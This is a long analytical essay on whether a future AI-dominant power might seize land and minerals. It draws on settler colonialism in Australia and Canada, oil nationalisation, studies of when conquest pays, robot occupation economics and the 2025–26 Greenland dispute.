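An AI-dominant power could build more robots, but it could not create land or copper deposits. It might therefore still want the land and minerals of people whose work it does not need. Strong powers have been in roughly that position before. In settler colonies such as Australia, newcomers wanted farmland and brought much of their own workforce, and most of the people already living on that land lost it. In the oil concessions of the twentieth century, foreign companies needed a great deal of money but fairly few workers to extract the oil. The governments of the oil states eventually gained ownership of it, although this took about seventy years and a coup removed one of the first leaders to try.

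### Wolfe's theory of settler colonies

The historian Patrick Wolfe's *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) gives the best-known explanation of what happened in the settler colonies. Most colonial rulers lived off the work of the people they ruled, so they needed those people alive, in place and reasonably obedient. Settlers wanted the land itself, and its inhabitants were in the way. Wolfe therefore argues that settler colonies follow a "logic of elimination", dissolving the existing society and building a new one on the land they have seized.

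Wolfe distinguishes elimination from genocide, though it has sometimes taken that form. Settlers could also eliminate a people by driving them away, or by absorbing them into the new society until nobody had a separate claim to the land. Wolfe called this a structure rather than an event because it continues long after the frontier fighting stops. According to Schayegh's *Settler colonial studies* (2024), Wolfe developed the idea in response to a 1992 ruling of Australia's High Court and the law that followed. These accepted Aboriginal claims to land, but only from people who could prove a continuous presence on it. That made it very hard for people to claim land from which settlers had driven their ancestors.

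Greer (2019) notes in *Settler Colonialism and Beyond* that British India and Australia are the standard pair of examples. The Indian Empire had about 294 million people in 1901, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Report on the Census Of India, 1901*. The small British minority taxed Indian farmers and left them farming, but this did not keep them fed. The census report attributes nearly five million deaths to famine.

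In Australia, settlers took the land for crops and livestock. *Large size of the Australian Indigenous population prior to its massive decline* (Williams, Tobler and colleagues, 2024) estimates from archaeological, genetic and ecological evidence that about 2.5 million people (range 1.1 to 4.4 million) lived there when the British arrived in 1788. Newcomers outnumbered Indigenous people from about 1847. About 200,000 Indigenous people remained in 1850 and 80,000 in 1930. Even if the original population was 250,000 to 300,000, as older estimates put it, it had fallen by about 70% by 1930.

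These figures fit Wolfe's contrast but are a weak test of it, because disease caused much of the decline. The first smallpox epidemic alone, which began in Sydney in 1789, probably killed between 40,000 and 220,000 people, according to James Cook University's *Modelling reveals Sydney's 1789 smallpox outbreak killed as many as 220,000 Indigenous Australians* (2026). Settlers killed at least tens of thousands, and perhaps more than 100,000. That upper figure is about 4% of the 2.4 million excess deaths that Williams and colleagues estimate for 1788 to 1861. Smallpox would have killed many of the same people even if the British had wanted their labour, though the loss of their land probably made later epidemics deadlier.

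India also had more than a hundred times as many people as Australia, so Britain could not have replaced the Indian population even if it had wanted to.

### What changed in Canada

Canada is a better test, because the newcomers' aims changed while the place stayed the same. Greer writes that until the late eighteenth century, Europeans wanted furs from most of what is now Canada. The Hudson's Bay Company and its French counterpart depended on Indigenous suppliers, and the French and British governments valued Indigenous allies in their wars. Both companies largely accepted Indigenous control of the land. In 1665 Louis XIV told the governor of New France not to let the French take Indigenous land just because it was better or more convenient. Around 1680 the Hudson's Bay Company told its governor not to occupy land without buying it.

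Fur traders had no reason to want their suppliers gone, but the trade still did great harm. It spread epidemics and firearms far into the interior and set off wars hundreds of miles from the nearest European settlement.

Farmers needed the land itself, and large-scale settlement began in eastern Canada in the last quarter of the eighteenth century. It spread across the prairies after 1869, when Canada acquired the Hudson's Bay Company's claims there. Officials who had once courted Indigenous nations as allies began to treat them as the "Indian problem". The new Canadian state confined Indigenous people to reserves run by government agents, who were backed by armed police, and sent children to residential schools intended to assimilate them.

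The timing supports Wolfe. People kept their land while Europeans needed them as suppliers and soldiers, and many lost it once Europeans wanted to farm it. However, settler numbers and state power grew over the same period, and either would have made the land easier to take, whatever the settlers wanted.

Canada also shows that the need to move people depends heavily on how the land will be used. Most of the country is unsuitable for farming, and settlers never occupied more than a fraction of it. A farming society wants nearly all the good land, whereas a mine or a data centre needs only a site, a road, and a supply of water and power. An AI-dominant power that wanted only a few thousand such sites might have no reason to move most people. If it wanted to cover whole regions with solar panels and factories, its needs would be closer to those of the prairie farmers.

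### Settlers who also wanted workers

Many settler colonies took local land and also used local labour. Englert's *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession* (2020) argues that Wolfe separates the two too sharply, and that some colonies moved from one to the other. A shorter version of the argument, *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (Developing Economics, 2020), lists Algeria, South Africa and Mexico as settler regimes that developed mainly by exploiting the people already there.

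Schayegh adds that the theory is partly circular. It holds that settler colonies replace the local people, but scholars in Wolfe's tradition tend to count a place as a settler colony only if the settlers became the majority and won independence. This excludes places where replacement failed. Wolfe called South Africa a colony with settlers rather than a settler colony, which removed the most awkward case from the comparison.

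In Kenya, settlers took land and then needed Africans to work it. Some Kikuyu and other African leaders forced their own people to do this work from before the First World War until after the Second. South Africa's white government ruled through appointed chiefs and, under laws passed between 1927 and 1959, created subordinate statelets for Africans. The government took away Africans' land and political rights, but the country's economy depended on their work. Africans remained the majority, and strikes later became one of their main ways of fighting white rule.

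Even in Australia, some Aboriginal people still had labour to withhold nearly two centuries after the British arrived. In 1966 the Gurindji, an Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory, went on strike for equal pay on the cattle stations where they worked, and won with the help of trade unions.

Wolfe's contrast holds only in a narrower form. Settlers who needed people's work still took their land, but had a reason to keep the former owners nearby. This left the former owners with some leverage and, in South Africa and Kenya, with enough people to take back the government.

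Settlers always needed labour, as Wolfe acknowledges in *The Settler Complex*, but they did not have to get it from local people. Settler colonies also used slaves, convicts and indentured workers, who had signed or been forced into contracts to work abroad for a fixed term. Millions of indentured workers came from Asia, especially India and China. Imported labour is probably the closest historical parallel to robots, since a colony that could import its workers had less need of the people already living there.

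Among settlers, employers often had the strongest interest in local workers. In Palestine before 1948, large Jewish farmers employed tens of thousands of Palestinians because they were cheaper than Jewish workers, and the Zionist labour movement criticised the farmers for it. Englert argues that settler workers more often pushed to exclude Indigenous people than to end settler rule. Broad automation would end settler workers' competition for jobs, but it would also end employers' demand for cheap local labour.

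### Minerals without a state

Greer treats mining, logging and hydroelectric dams as a separate form of colonialism, which he calls extractivism. He writes that the only way Indigenous people could cooperate with settlers "was by disappearing." Extractive companies, however, can make deals with local people, because the companies usually want the resource for a few decades and have little interest in living there.

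Some of these deals have been worth having. The operators of the Ekati diamond mine in Canada's Northwest Territories offered Dene communities job guarantees and other benefits, and pipeline companies have offered Indigenous communities part-ownership. The Cree of northern Quebec won compensation in the 1970s for land flooded by the James Bay hydroelectric project, and twenty years later they stopped the damming of the Great Whale River.

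But Don Balsillie, a Dene chief, said of mining around Yellowknife that the government got royalties, the shareholders got cash and "the First Nations got the shaft." The job guarantees would also be worth little if the mine ran itself. Local people would be left with whatever ownership, legal rights or ability to obstruct they had. The Cree could use these against a democratic government that was at least nominally their own, but an outside population could not count on the AI-dominant power's courts.

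### How oil governments became owners

Most large oil-exporting countries had governments that foreign companies had to deal with, and over time those governments got much better terms. In 1901 the Shah of Iran sold a British investor the right to look for oil in most of the country for sixty years, in return for cash, shares and 16% of the profits. By 1950 Saudi Arabia had negotiated half the profits of the American companies working there.

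Iran tried to go further by nationalising its oil industry in 1951, and its prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, refused to give way. Britain and the United States used political pressure and naval deployments to stop Iran from selling its oil, and government revenue fell. In 1953 the CIA and Britain's MI6 organised a coup that removed Mossadegh. British officials had warned that a settlement on his terms would endanger oil interests worldwide. "We have a duty to stay and use force to protect our interest," they wrote, as quoted in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2026).

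A settlement in 1954 gave Iran half the profits but left a group of Western companies in control of production. Saudi Arabia had already obtained the same share without a confrontation. Very few other governments dared to reopen their contracts over the next decade.

Oil states suddenly took control of production from foreign companies in the early 1970s. Algeria took a majority stake in French oil companies' operations there in 1971, and Iraq nationalised its main foreign-owned oil company in 1972. Saudi Arabia acquired 25% of the American-owned company Aramco in 1973, 60% in 1974 and all of it by 1980. Paltseva and colleagues report that expropriations of foreign firms across all industries rose from about 15 a year to about 40 after 1967.

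In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, stopped selling oil to the United States and some other supporters of Israel. They also cut production, which affected every importer. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months, and no Western country sent troops. The exporters made a great deal of money, but the embargo was less effective as political leverage. Arab governments lifted it for the United States in March 1974 without the full Israeli withdrawal they had demanded.

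Paltseva and colleagues use data on 7,450 oil and gas fields in 75 countries to measure how the division of profits changed. They find that the government's share of oil profits rose by about 20 percentage points in countries with few checks on their leaders. Based on the averages in their data, governments in these countries collected about 71% of a field's lifetime profits.

### The obsolescing bargain

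Some of this shift would have happened without any change in world politics. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that a foreign investor's bargaining power fades after it invests, which he called the obsolescing bargain. As Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2009) summarise it, the first deal favours the company, but the government can then hold its assets hostage and impose new conditions.

Suppose an oil field costs $1 billion to develop and then earns $300 million a year, after running costs, for ten years. Ignoring interest, the company needs at least $100 million a year to get its money back, so it will not build if the government asks for more than $200 million a year at the outset. Once the company has drilled the wells, the government can ask for $290 million a year, because the company is better off staying for $10 million a year than leaving with nothing.

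A government that does this may scare off the next investor, and in the past it also risked a visit from a foreign navy. Paltseva and colleagues combine these considerations in a model. A government will keep to its deal with the company only if

δV ≥ (1 − e)(r − T)

Here V is the value of what the government expects to collect in future if the deal holds, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the future. The field's revenue this year is r and the company pays T in tax, so the government could seize the remaining r − T. The chance that outside force or a court would stop the seizure is e.

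If a government could seize $100 million but the attempt has an 80% chance of failing, the company needs to promise it future payments worth only $20 million. If nobody will stop the government, the promise has to be worth the full $100 million. The company's best response is to invest slowly and put off paying taxes, so that the government always has more to lose later. In line with this, the data show that after the late 1960s, American, British and French companies took about three years longer to bring fields to the same stage of production in countries with weak institutions than in comparable places. The delays cost each host country an average of more than $1 billion a year, but the countries' larger share of the profits more than made up for it.

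The same model is discouraging for anyone bargaining with an AI-dominant power. If outside force can always uphold a contract, e is 1 and the right-hand side of the condition is zero. In that case, a company that sets its own terms pays the government no more than the government would have had without a deal. Cheap robot soldiers could move e much closer to 1.

A host government would also gain less by seizing automated equipment. Seizing an oilfield benefits a government if it can run the wells itself or hire someone who can. If the drills and trucks depend on software that their foreign owner can switch off, the government may be left with equipment it cannot use. It would still have the oil or ore but, as before the investment, would need to find someone to extract it.

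### Why 1973 went differently from 1951

In 1951, Iran's customers could manage without its oil. A few large Western companies handled most of the oil sold internationally, and they replaced the lost supply by pumping more in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. They could do this quickly enough to wait for Iranian oil to return. By 1973, demand had grown and American wells were already producing at full capacity. When the Arab exporters cut supplies together that year, nobody could replace that much oil within months.

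By then, more buyers were also competing for the oil. In a thesis on bargaining in the oil industry, Vivoda (2008) quotes Vernon's observation that rivalry between companies "has diluted the unique strengths of any single enterprise." A government that quarrelled with one company could turn to another, or to a state-owned buyer from a country short of oil.

An oil state could also turn to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers helped Iraq develop the North Rumaila field before Iraq nationalised its main foreign oil company in 1972. The field gave Iraq its own oil to sell while it fought the company over the rest. The United States had to consider that pressing a government too hard might drive it to the Soviet side.

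Using force had meanwhile become harder, especially politically. The Vietnam War turned much of the American public against foreign interventions, and Britain withdrew its forces from the Gulf by 1971. After 1967, American, British and French military interventions fell from about 2.4 a year to one.

Two episodes can't show which of these changes mattered most. Several economists emphasise high oil prices, which give governments more to gain from a takeover. But Paltseva and colleagues have fairly good evidence that the retreat of Western militaries had an effect of its own. They looked at contracts signed before 1967 and found that host governments' share of the profits rose clearly after 1970 when the companies were American, British or French. The rise was much weaker for companies from other rich countries, which faced the same oil prices but had never had that kind of military backing.

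The process also reversed after the Iranian revolution of 1979, when the United States stationed troops in several Middle Eastern countries. The troops did not invade anyone, but after they arrived, host governments' share of oil profits fell and companies brought production forward. Presumably the troops made expropriation look riskier to host governments, though they may also have reassured companies about war and revolution.

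Law and consent also mattered. A foreign company needed a government to grant it legal title, protect its pipelines and keep order at the port. In the early 1950s the British company threatened to sue anyone who bought Iranian oil, which it claimed to own. By 1974 the UN General Assembly had declared that states had permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, so buyers could deal with the new owners more safely. The peoples of Australia and the Canadian prairies had no such standing with the governments that took their land. Recognised statehood, rather than the difference between land and oil, may therefore explain part of why the oil states fared better.

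An AI-dominant power would face no rival strong enough to do what the Soviet Union did. Other countries might still want to buy the minerals, but they could pay less and offer little protection. The dominant power might also find it easy to use force. The only leverage exporters would keep from 1973 is the time a buyer needs to find another source, and this would apply only to minerals found in few places. China's recent restrictions on rare earths show that such minerals can still give a country strong bargaining power, though China has nuclear weapons and its rivals cannot easily coerce it.

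### Who received the oil money

In the oil states, governments held the leverage because oilfields employ few people relative to the revenue they produce. The economist Hossein Mahdavy analysed such rentier states in 1970, using Iran as his main example.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether living on oil made governments less accountable. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. He argued that this was partly because rulers with oil money could keep taxes low and hand out favours, which reduced the demand for a say in government, and partly because they could afford more police and soldiers.

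Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Oil exporters differ from other countries in many ways besides oil, so comparing the two groups can mislead. They instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in 2014. They replied that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept much of the money, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. If so, the takeovers that gave governments leverage over foreigners also weakened citizens' hold over their governments. That fits the jump in government shares that Paltseva and colleagues measured, but many other things changed in the 1970s, and the resource curse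 is still disputed.

Democracy is only one measure of who gained. Kuwait's rulers spent part of their oil income on free schools, health care and government jobs for citizens, and living standards rose enormously. Other oil governments spent far more on weapons or themselves. Kuwaitis were luckier in their rulers, and the country had few enough citizens that the government could afford to be generous. But in both kinds of country, ordinary people could not stop oil production by refusing to work.

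Rulers of oil states in the 1970s still needed clerks, teachers and soldiers, even if they hired some of them abroad, so they had to keep a fair number of people content. A government that sold minerals to an AI-dominant power and used the proceeds to buy automated administration and policing would need fewer workers, and so would have fewer people to keep content. Its citizens could receive a smaller share of the mineral income than those of past oil states did, even if the government bargained well.

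## Seizing territory: estimates of when conquest pays

A country can charge for its copper only while its customers would rather pay than invade. Since the Second World War, rich countries have mostly bought foreign oil and metals instead of seizing the territory that holds them. Several researchers have tried to explain why, and automation would undermine some of their explanations much more than others.

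### What Germany took from France

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman concluded that ruthless invaders could repress opposition and compel a defeated industrial society to work for them. He examined the German occupations in both world wars, the occupation of Germany's Ruhr region in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and Soviet economic relations with Eastern Europe. For decades, many scholars had assumed that conquering a modern industrial country could not pay, because a nationalistic population would strike, sabotage machinery and work slowly until the occupier was spending more than it took.

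Occupied France supplied about half of the income that Germany extracted from Western Europe. At the armistice talks in 1940, the Germans demanded 400 million francs a day, supposedly to cover the cost of the occupation. That comes to 146 billion francs a year, close to what France actually paid in 1941. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, give the annual payments:

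| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

After adjusting for inflation, the total was 111% of France's GDP in 1939. By comparison, the reparations France paid after losing the war of 1870–71 were about 25% of one year's GDP. The shares in the table are somewhat too high, because official GDP excluded a large black market. But the payments leave out what the Germans looted, much of it in 1940.

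The Germans spent most of this money in France. The Bank of France credited their account with francs, which they used to buy French goods. They also set an exchange rate that overvalued the German mark by at least 50%, which made those goods cheap for German soldiers. The Vichy government, which had to provide the money, raised 30% of it through taxes and 36% through borrowing, and created the rest.

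Germany therefore relied on French tax collectors and bankers much as a colonial governor relied on chiefs and clerks, but this gave the French very little influence over how much they paid. Their negotiators protested against the daily charge, and France had to pay it anyway. Vichy kept much of the control over how to raise the money, but according to Occhino and colleagues, it saw collaboration as the lesser evil because the alternative was violent seizure. The leverage people get from their labour evidently depends on how far the stronger side will go to punish a refusal.

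Liberman attributes the fall in French output during the occupation to a shortage of raw materials, and thinks resistance had little to do with it. He argues that industrial populations may be easier to control than farming ones. City workers must buy their food, so an occupier can tell them to work or starve. Better transport and communications also help the occupier punish resistance quickly. Writing well before facial recognition, Liberman expected cameras and computerised records to help the police more than the resistance.

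He estimated that a conquered industrial economy could add at least half as much to the conqueror's strength as the economy of a committed ally. In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Brooks raised two main objections to the evidence for this estimate. One was that the sample contains only countries that an invader had managed to occupy. France fell in six weeks, and a people that put up little resistance to invasion may also put up little afterwards. Had Germany conquered Britain, it might have met much more resistance there.

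Liberman's weakest case is the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, his only one from after 1945. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war but little from the rest of the region, and it later subsidized its allies heavily to prevent unrest. A 1988 report estimated the subsidy at $17 billion a year, which shocked the Soviet prime minister. Brooks seems right that the empire lost money, although Soviet leaders wanted it mainly as a military buffer.

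Liberman also leaves out the cost of winning the war and of any sanctions or retaliation by other states. He accepts that conquest usually doesn't pay once these costs are included. The omission is serious for a book about Germany, which lost all its conquests within five years. It matters less for an AI-dominant power, which would win its wars easily and have no equal to retaliate against it.

### Why advanced economies may be poor prizes

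Brooks argues that conquering an advanced economy has become less profitable even if nobody there resists. An invader can take food or machine tools home, but much of a modern economy's wealth is what people know. The most skilled people are often the most able to leave. Those who stay are hard to supervise, because a guard can't tell whether an engineer is thinking about a problem or pretending to.

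Advanced economies also depend on constant innovation, and occupation discourages it. Investors will not fund a risky new product if the occupier might confiscate the profits. The occupier can supply the capital itself, but then has less to invest at home. It will probably also want to watch what people make in case it is for the resistance, and close supervision tends to reduce innovation.

Production has also spread across borders. An invader that captured a car industry used to get nearly everything it needed to make cars. By the 1990s it might get only a transmission factory, because the engines and body panels were made in other countries. It could pay to build the missing plants or buy the parts. It could also sell the transmissions, but the buyers would probably look for a safer supplier. Money is even easier to move than factories. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, its soldiers searched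 the computers of Kuwait City's banks and found that the deposits had already gone abroad.

Companies also share research with foreign partners. IBM, Siemens and Toshiba formed an alliance in 1992 to develop a memory chip. If one partner's country had destroyed another partner's laboratory, it would have hurt its own company. Investing abroad has also become much easier. Annual flows of foreign direct investment rose from about $60 billion in 1985 to $315 billion in 1995. If a company can build or buy a factory in another country, its government has less reason to seize one.

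Brooks doesn't think any one of these arguments is decisive, and he applies them only to the most advanced countries. No such country has been occupied, so he has no accounts from an actual occupation to present. His reasoning about incentives is careful, but it is weaker evidence than Liberman's figures for what occupiers could extract.

Broad automation would remove much of the case against conquest. If AI can do the engineers' work, an occupier doesn't need them to stay or cooperate. It can bring its own software and machines, and do its research at home. The dispersal of production would still limit the gains from conquest while the AI-dominant power needed foreign parts, but if it needed only one part, the factory that made it could become an unusually attractive target. The occupier would have to capture the factory undamaged and work out how to run it, which might be very hard.

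An advanced country's skills would then be worth much less to a conqueror, but its land would still be there. Brooks's argument never applied well to places whose wealth lay in the ground, because conquest can drive away or demotivate skilled workers but leaves an oilfield in place. Automation could put Japan or the Netherlands in the same position. Any minerals, power supplies or sites they had might be worth taking even though their people would not be worth capturing.

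### Why rich countries don't seize oilfields

*Crude Calculations* (Coe and Markowitz, 2021) offers an explanation for why the United States has not conquered the Persian Gulf if oil is so easy to seize and sell. The explanation is based on productivity, meaning how much a country gets out of its workers and equipment. A more productive country needs fewer soldiers and weapons to win a war and hold the territory, but each one costs it more because the same people and money could have produced more at home.

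A simplified version of the argument is

profit = R − F × h / m

where R is what the conqueror takes, F is the amount of military work needed, m is how much of that work one soldier does with the equipment provided, and h is what the soldier and equipment would have produced in civilian life. Productivity can raise both m and h. Conquest gets cheaper if m rises faster, and dearer if h does.

Suppose a conquest would bring in $80 billion a year and needs a million soldiers, each of whom could have produced $50,000 a year at home. The lost output costs $50 billion a year, leaving a profit of $30 billion. A few decades later, each soldier is twice as effective, so 500,000 are enough. But each could now have produced $200,000 a year at home, so the cost rises to $100 billion and the same conquest loses $20 billion a year.

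Which effect is larger depends on where a country invests in innovation. Coe and Markowitz find that since at least 1950 most of this investment has gone into civilian technology, so h should have risen faster than m. They test the argument on the Gulf's oil and gas, which are among the most tempting targets for conquest. They compare two possible conquerors with very different productivity, the United States and Iraq, and use the costs of comparable wars to set upper and lower bounds on what each could have gained.

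In the results, the United States would need fewer resources to conquer territory, but those resources would be worth much more in other uses. On balance, higher productivity reduces the profit from conquest. Coe and Markowitz conclude that the reduction is large enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's highly productive states.

Of these explanations, this one gives an AI-dominant power's neighbours the most reason to worry, because it covers easily extracted wealth and makes clear which quantities would have to change for conquest to pay. It also fits Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. But comparing two possible conquerors of one region is a small test, and the costs of past wars are a rough guide to the costs of a war that nobody fought. An American-led coalition also drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, so outsiders can make even a conquest that looks profitable fail.

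### When the soldiers are machines

Human soldiers are expensive for a rich country partly because they could otherwise be working in offices or factories. An AI-dominant power could build extra robots for an occupation without taking any from other work. Once robots are plentiful, the cost of using one as a guard should fall towards the cost of building and running it.

Advances in civilian technology would also carry over more directly to military use. For example, a robot that can navigate a warehouse has some of the abilities a military robot needs to search a building. Civilian innovation would then raise m along with h, and the gap that made conquest unprofitable for rich countries might stop growing.

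This invented example only illustrates the calculation. A territory of 20 million people sells ore to an AI-dominant power for $40 billion a year. Mining and shipping the ore costs $10 billion a year whoever owns the mine, so seizing the territory would save the power $30 billion a year. The invasion costs $100 billion, or $5 billion a year if spread over 20 years without interest. The occupation needs one guard for every 50 people, or 400,000 guards.

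| Yearly cost of one guard | All guards | Total yearly cost of taking | Result compared with buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $80 billion | $85 billion | loses $55 billion |
| $62,500 | $25 billion | $30 billion | breaks even |
| $50,000 | $20 billion | $25 billion | gains $5 billion |
| $10,000 | $4 billion | $9 billion | gains $21 billion |

Taking the ore is cheaper than buying it if a guard costs less than $62,500. At $200,000, roughly what a well-equipped human soldier might cost, buying is far cheaper. Only the cost per guard changes between the rows, so the result depends entirely on the assumption that the power can have as many guards as it wants at the stated price.

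If robots are still scarce, that assumption fails. Suppose one costs $50,000 a year to run but could do $70,000 worth of work in a factory. Using it as a guard then costs $70,000 a year in lost factory work, and the conquest's apparent gain of $5 billion a year becomes a loss of $3 billion. Robots would be especially valuable while the economy was growing quickly. If they could double their number every year, as Tom Davidson's estimate for a fully automated economy roughly implies, 100,000 robots sent abroad for three years could have become 800,000 at home.

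An AI-dominant power might have little interest in conquest during its fastest growth. It might become more interested once it had plenty of machines but too few resources for them to work on. The exception is when a shortage is already limiting growth. If the power can't build more robots without a certain metal, seizing the mine may be the best use of the robots it has.

Resistance can also change the result. If sabotage stopped half the mining and the power had to buy the missing ore elsewhere at the old price, it would save only $15 billion a year. It would then lose $10 billion if guards cost $50,000 each, but still gain $6 billion if they cost $10,000.

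Cheap occupation would hurt the territory even if nobody invaded. If guards cost $10,000 each, taking the ore would cost the power $19 billion a year, including mining. Charging more than that for the ore would give the power a financial reason to invade. To avoid this, the territory would have to let its income above mining costs fall from $30 billion to at most $9 billion.

On the other hand, the buyer might not care much about the money. Thirty billion dollars is only 0.1% of the present American economy, and would be a smaller share of a much larger one. A very rich power could keep paying to avoid the trouble of conquest, or out of decency. The territory is in most danger if it tries to use its leverage. Cutting off the ore would threaten much more than $30 billion of production and give the buyer a reason to seize the territory to prevent another cutoff.

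### Automated occupation

The political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, expects automation to make occupation attractive again. He thinks the labour that occupation requires helped to end European colonialism and to limit conquest after 1945. Firepower didn't replace that labour because, as he puts it, "heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control." Powerful countries found it more efficient to let local dictators govern and to buy what they wanted.

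Gartzke's view of why rich countries stopped seizing territory is close to Coe and Markowitz's. He argues that ancient Rome might have conquered all of Europe and Asia with modern weapons, but making them would have required a modern economy, and countries with modern economies find trade far more appealing than conquest. He also writes that Israel could have conquered the neighbours it fought, but would then have had to administer large Arab populations.

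Ground robots could do the patrols and other routine work of an occupation at much lower cost than reliable human soldiers. Gartzke suggests that states might use them to plunder resources or to keep territory out of a competitor's hands, though a power with no serious competitors would have less reason to deny territory to others. An occupier with enough machines would also remove the local dictator, its last remaining collaborator, because it would no longer need to give him a share.

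Part of Gartzke's argument points towards less conquest. He expects armies to depend more on factories and less on large populations, so land taken for its people and farms would add less to a country's military strength. The winner of a war between robot armies would want to capture or destroy the loser's industry. Land taken for minerals that the factories need, however, could become more valuable.

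Gartzke also expects wars to become more frequent but less decisive. A government that risks only machines needs less public support to start a war. Its enemy may conclude that the government doesn't care much about the outcome, and try to outlast it or attack its civilians. A power might easily enter a territory and still be dealing with the consequences years later.

In the article, Gartzke makes a theoretical argument with historical examples but doesn't estimate what an automated occupation would cost. The machines it would require are also some way off. Drones can already watch a road and bomb a truck, but a guard must also search a house, calm a crowd and notice a street vendor who wasn't there the day before.

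*Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023 and published by the research organisation RAND in July 2026, comes closer to testing such claims. It uses a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting, or increasing the political benefit. None of these effects is certain, and each would make war only marginally more likely.

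The study also tested whether robots would make a war more popular, using a scenario of Russian military intervention. Robotic technology had no significant effect on support among the Russian public, and moral arguments mattered most. This is some evidence against the idea that governments will find it easier to win public support for a war with fewer casualties. But the respondents were judging an imagined war and had not experienced its casualties, so the test may miss part of the effect.

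*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* recommends that the United States develop technology that improves its chances of winning and makes it cheaper to mobilise, so that its promises to defend others are more credible. This advice assumes a defender strong enough to make an attacker hesitate, which countries facing an AI-dominant power would not have. Technology would still lower the attacker's costs and improve its chances of winning, but without deterrence by a strong defender, the main offsetting effect in the model.

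### The dispute over Greenland

American pressure on Denmark over Greenland is the closest current case of a much stronger state considering taking territory it could already use. Greenland has about 57,000 people, largely governs itself and is well placed between North America and Russia. It also has rare earth deposits, though President Trump has said he wanted the island for national security rather than minerals.

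The Truman administration offered Denmark $100 million in gold for Greenland in 1946, and Trump proposed buying it in 2019. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, he refused to rule out using military or economic force to get it. A year later he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him.

The United States already had most of what it would need to defend Greenland. A 1951 agreement with Denmark let it build and run bases in agreed areas and station troops there. It had thousands of troops in Greenland during the Cold War and chose to cut that to fewer than 200, at a single base. American companies could also apply to mine there. Ownership would have added permanence, control over who else could invest, and presumably some prestige, but very little military access beyond what Denmark was willing to give.

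Taking Greenland by force would have been militarily easy for the United States. At one guard for every 50 people, an occupation would take about 1,140 guards, which the United States could have afforded at any time since 1951. The cost of occupation therefore can't be what restrained it, and cheaper soldiers would hardly have changed its decision.

The likely restraints were political and economic. Denmark belongs to NATO, so an invasion would have wrecked the main American alliance and broken the long-standing norm against annexation. European governments sent small contingents of troops to Greenland and discussed retaliating against the threatened tariffs. American share prices fell about 2% on 20 January 2026. The next day Trump said he would not use force, then announced the framework of a deal with NATO's secretary general and dropped the tariff threat. The timing suggests that the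 prospect of economic damage had some effect, but he may also have meant the threats as a bargaining tactic from the start.

In September 2026, Trump announced a final deal that he said gave the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland" (CBS News, *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S*, 2026). Denmark and Greenland replied that the deal ceded no sovereignty (The Irish Times, *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory's sovereignty*, 2026).

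The text of *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* supports the Danish account on that point. It amends and supplements the 1951 agreement, and its preamble reaffirms Denmark's sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It also calls the American military's role in defending the island irreplaceable, "now and in the future." Working from public statements before the text came out, Mehdi (2026) concluded in *Control without sovereignty* that much of the deal extended a military presence that had existed since 1951. After twenty months of pressure, the United States seems to have gained a larger and more secure version of what it already had.

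This outcome fits Gartzke's distinction between conquest, which doesn't need the owner's consent, and coercion, which makes the owner agree to hand something over. Trump got an agreement, which Denmark and Greenland could have refused to sign. But he had talked openly of taking the island, and that presumably affected what they were willing to sign.

An AI-dominant power would have less to fear from such a dispute, because it could manage without its allies' soldiers and perhaps eventually without their trade. Its companies' share prices might still fall, but those companies would depend less on foreign customers and suppliers. The existing agreement would be the most durable restraint, because a power that already has access to the bases and mines it wants would gain little by owning the territory. The agreement would protect a small country only as long as that country kept granting the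 access.

Denmark's parliament unanimously ratified the Greenland agreement on 19 November 2026. Jacobsen and Little (2026) report in *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict* that it hoped to end the standoff over the island's future.

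## Withholding minerals, chips and sites: the record from 2023 to 2026

China has withheld supplies from the United States several times since 2023, and its restrictions on rare earths in 2025 stopped some car factories and helped it win concessions from Washington. This is the best recent evidence on whether a country can gain by refusing to supply a leader in AI. Denmark and Greenland never tried to withhold anything from the United States. No government has yet refused to sell it advanced chips or the machines that make them. The leverage of those suppliers depends largely on how long American industry would take to replace them.

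### Control of a hub

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how states can use economic ties to coerce others. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state can also collect information on whatever passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

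Farrell and Newman's best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After 2001, the US Treasury began using SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to cut off most Iranian banks. The power that a hub like SWIFT provides disappears if others can bypass it, so the time they need to find a substitute matters here as much as it did for colonial labour.

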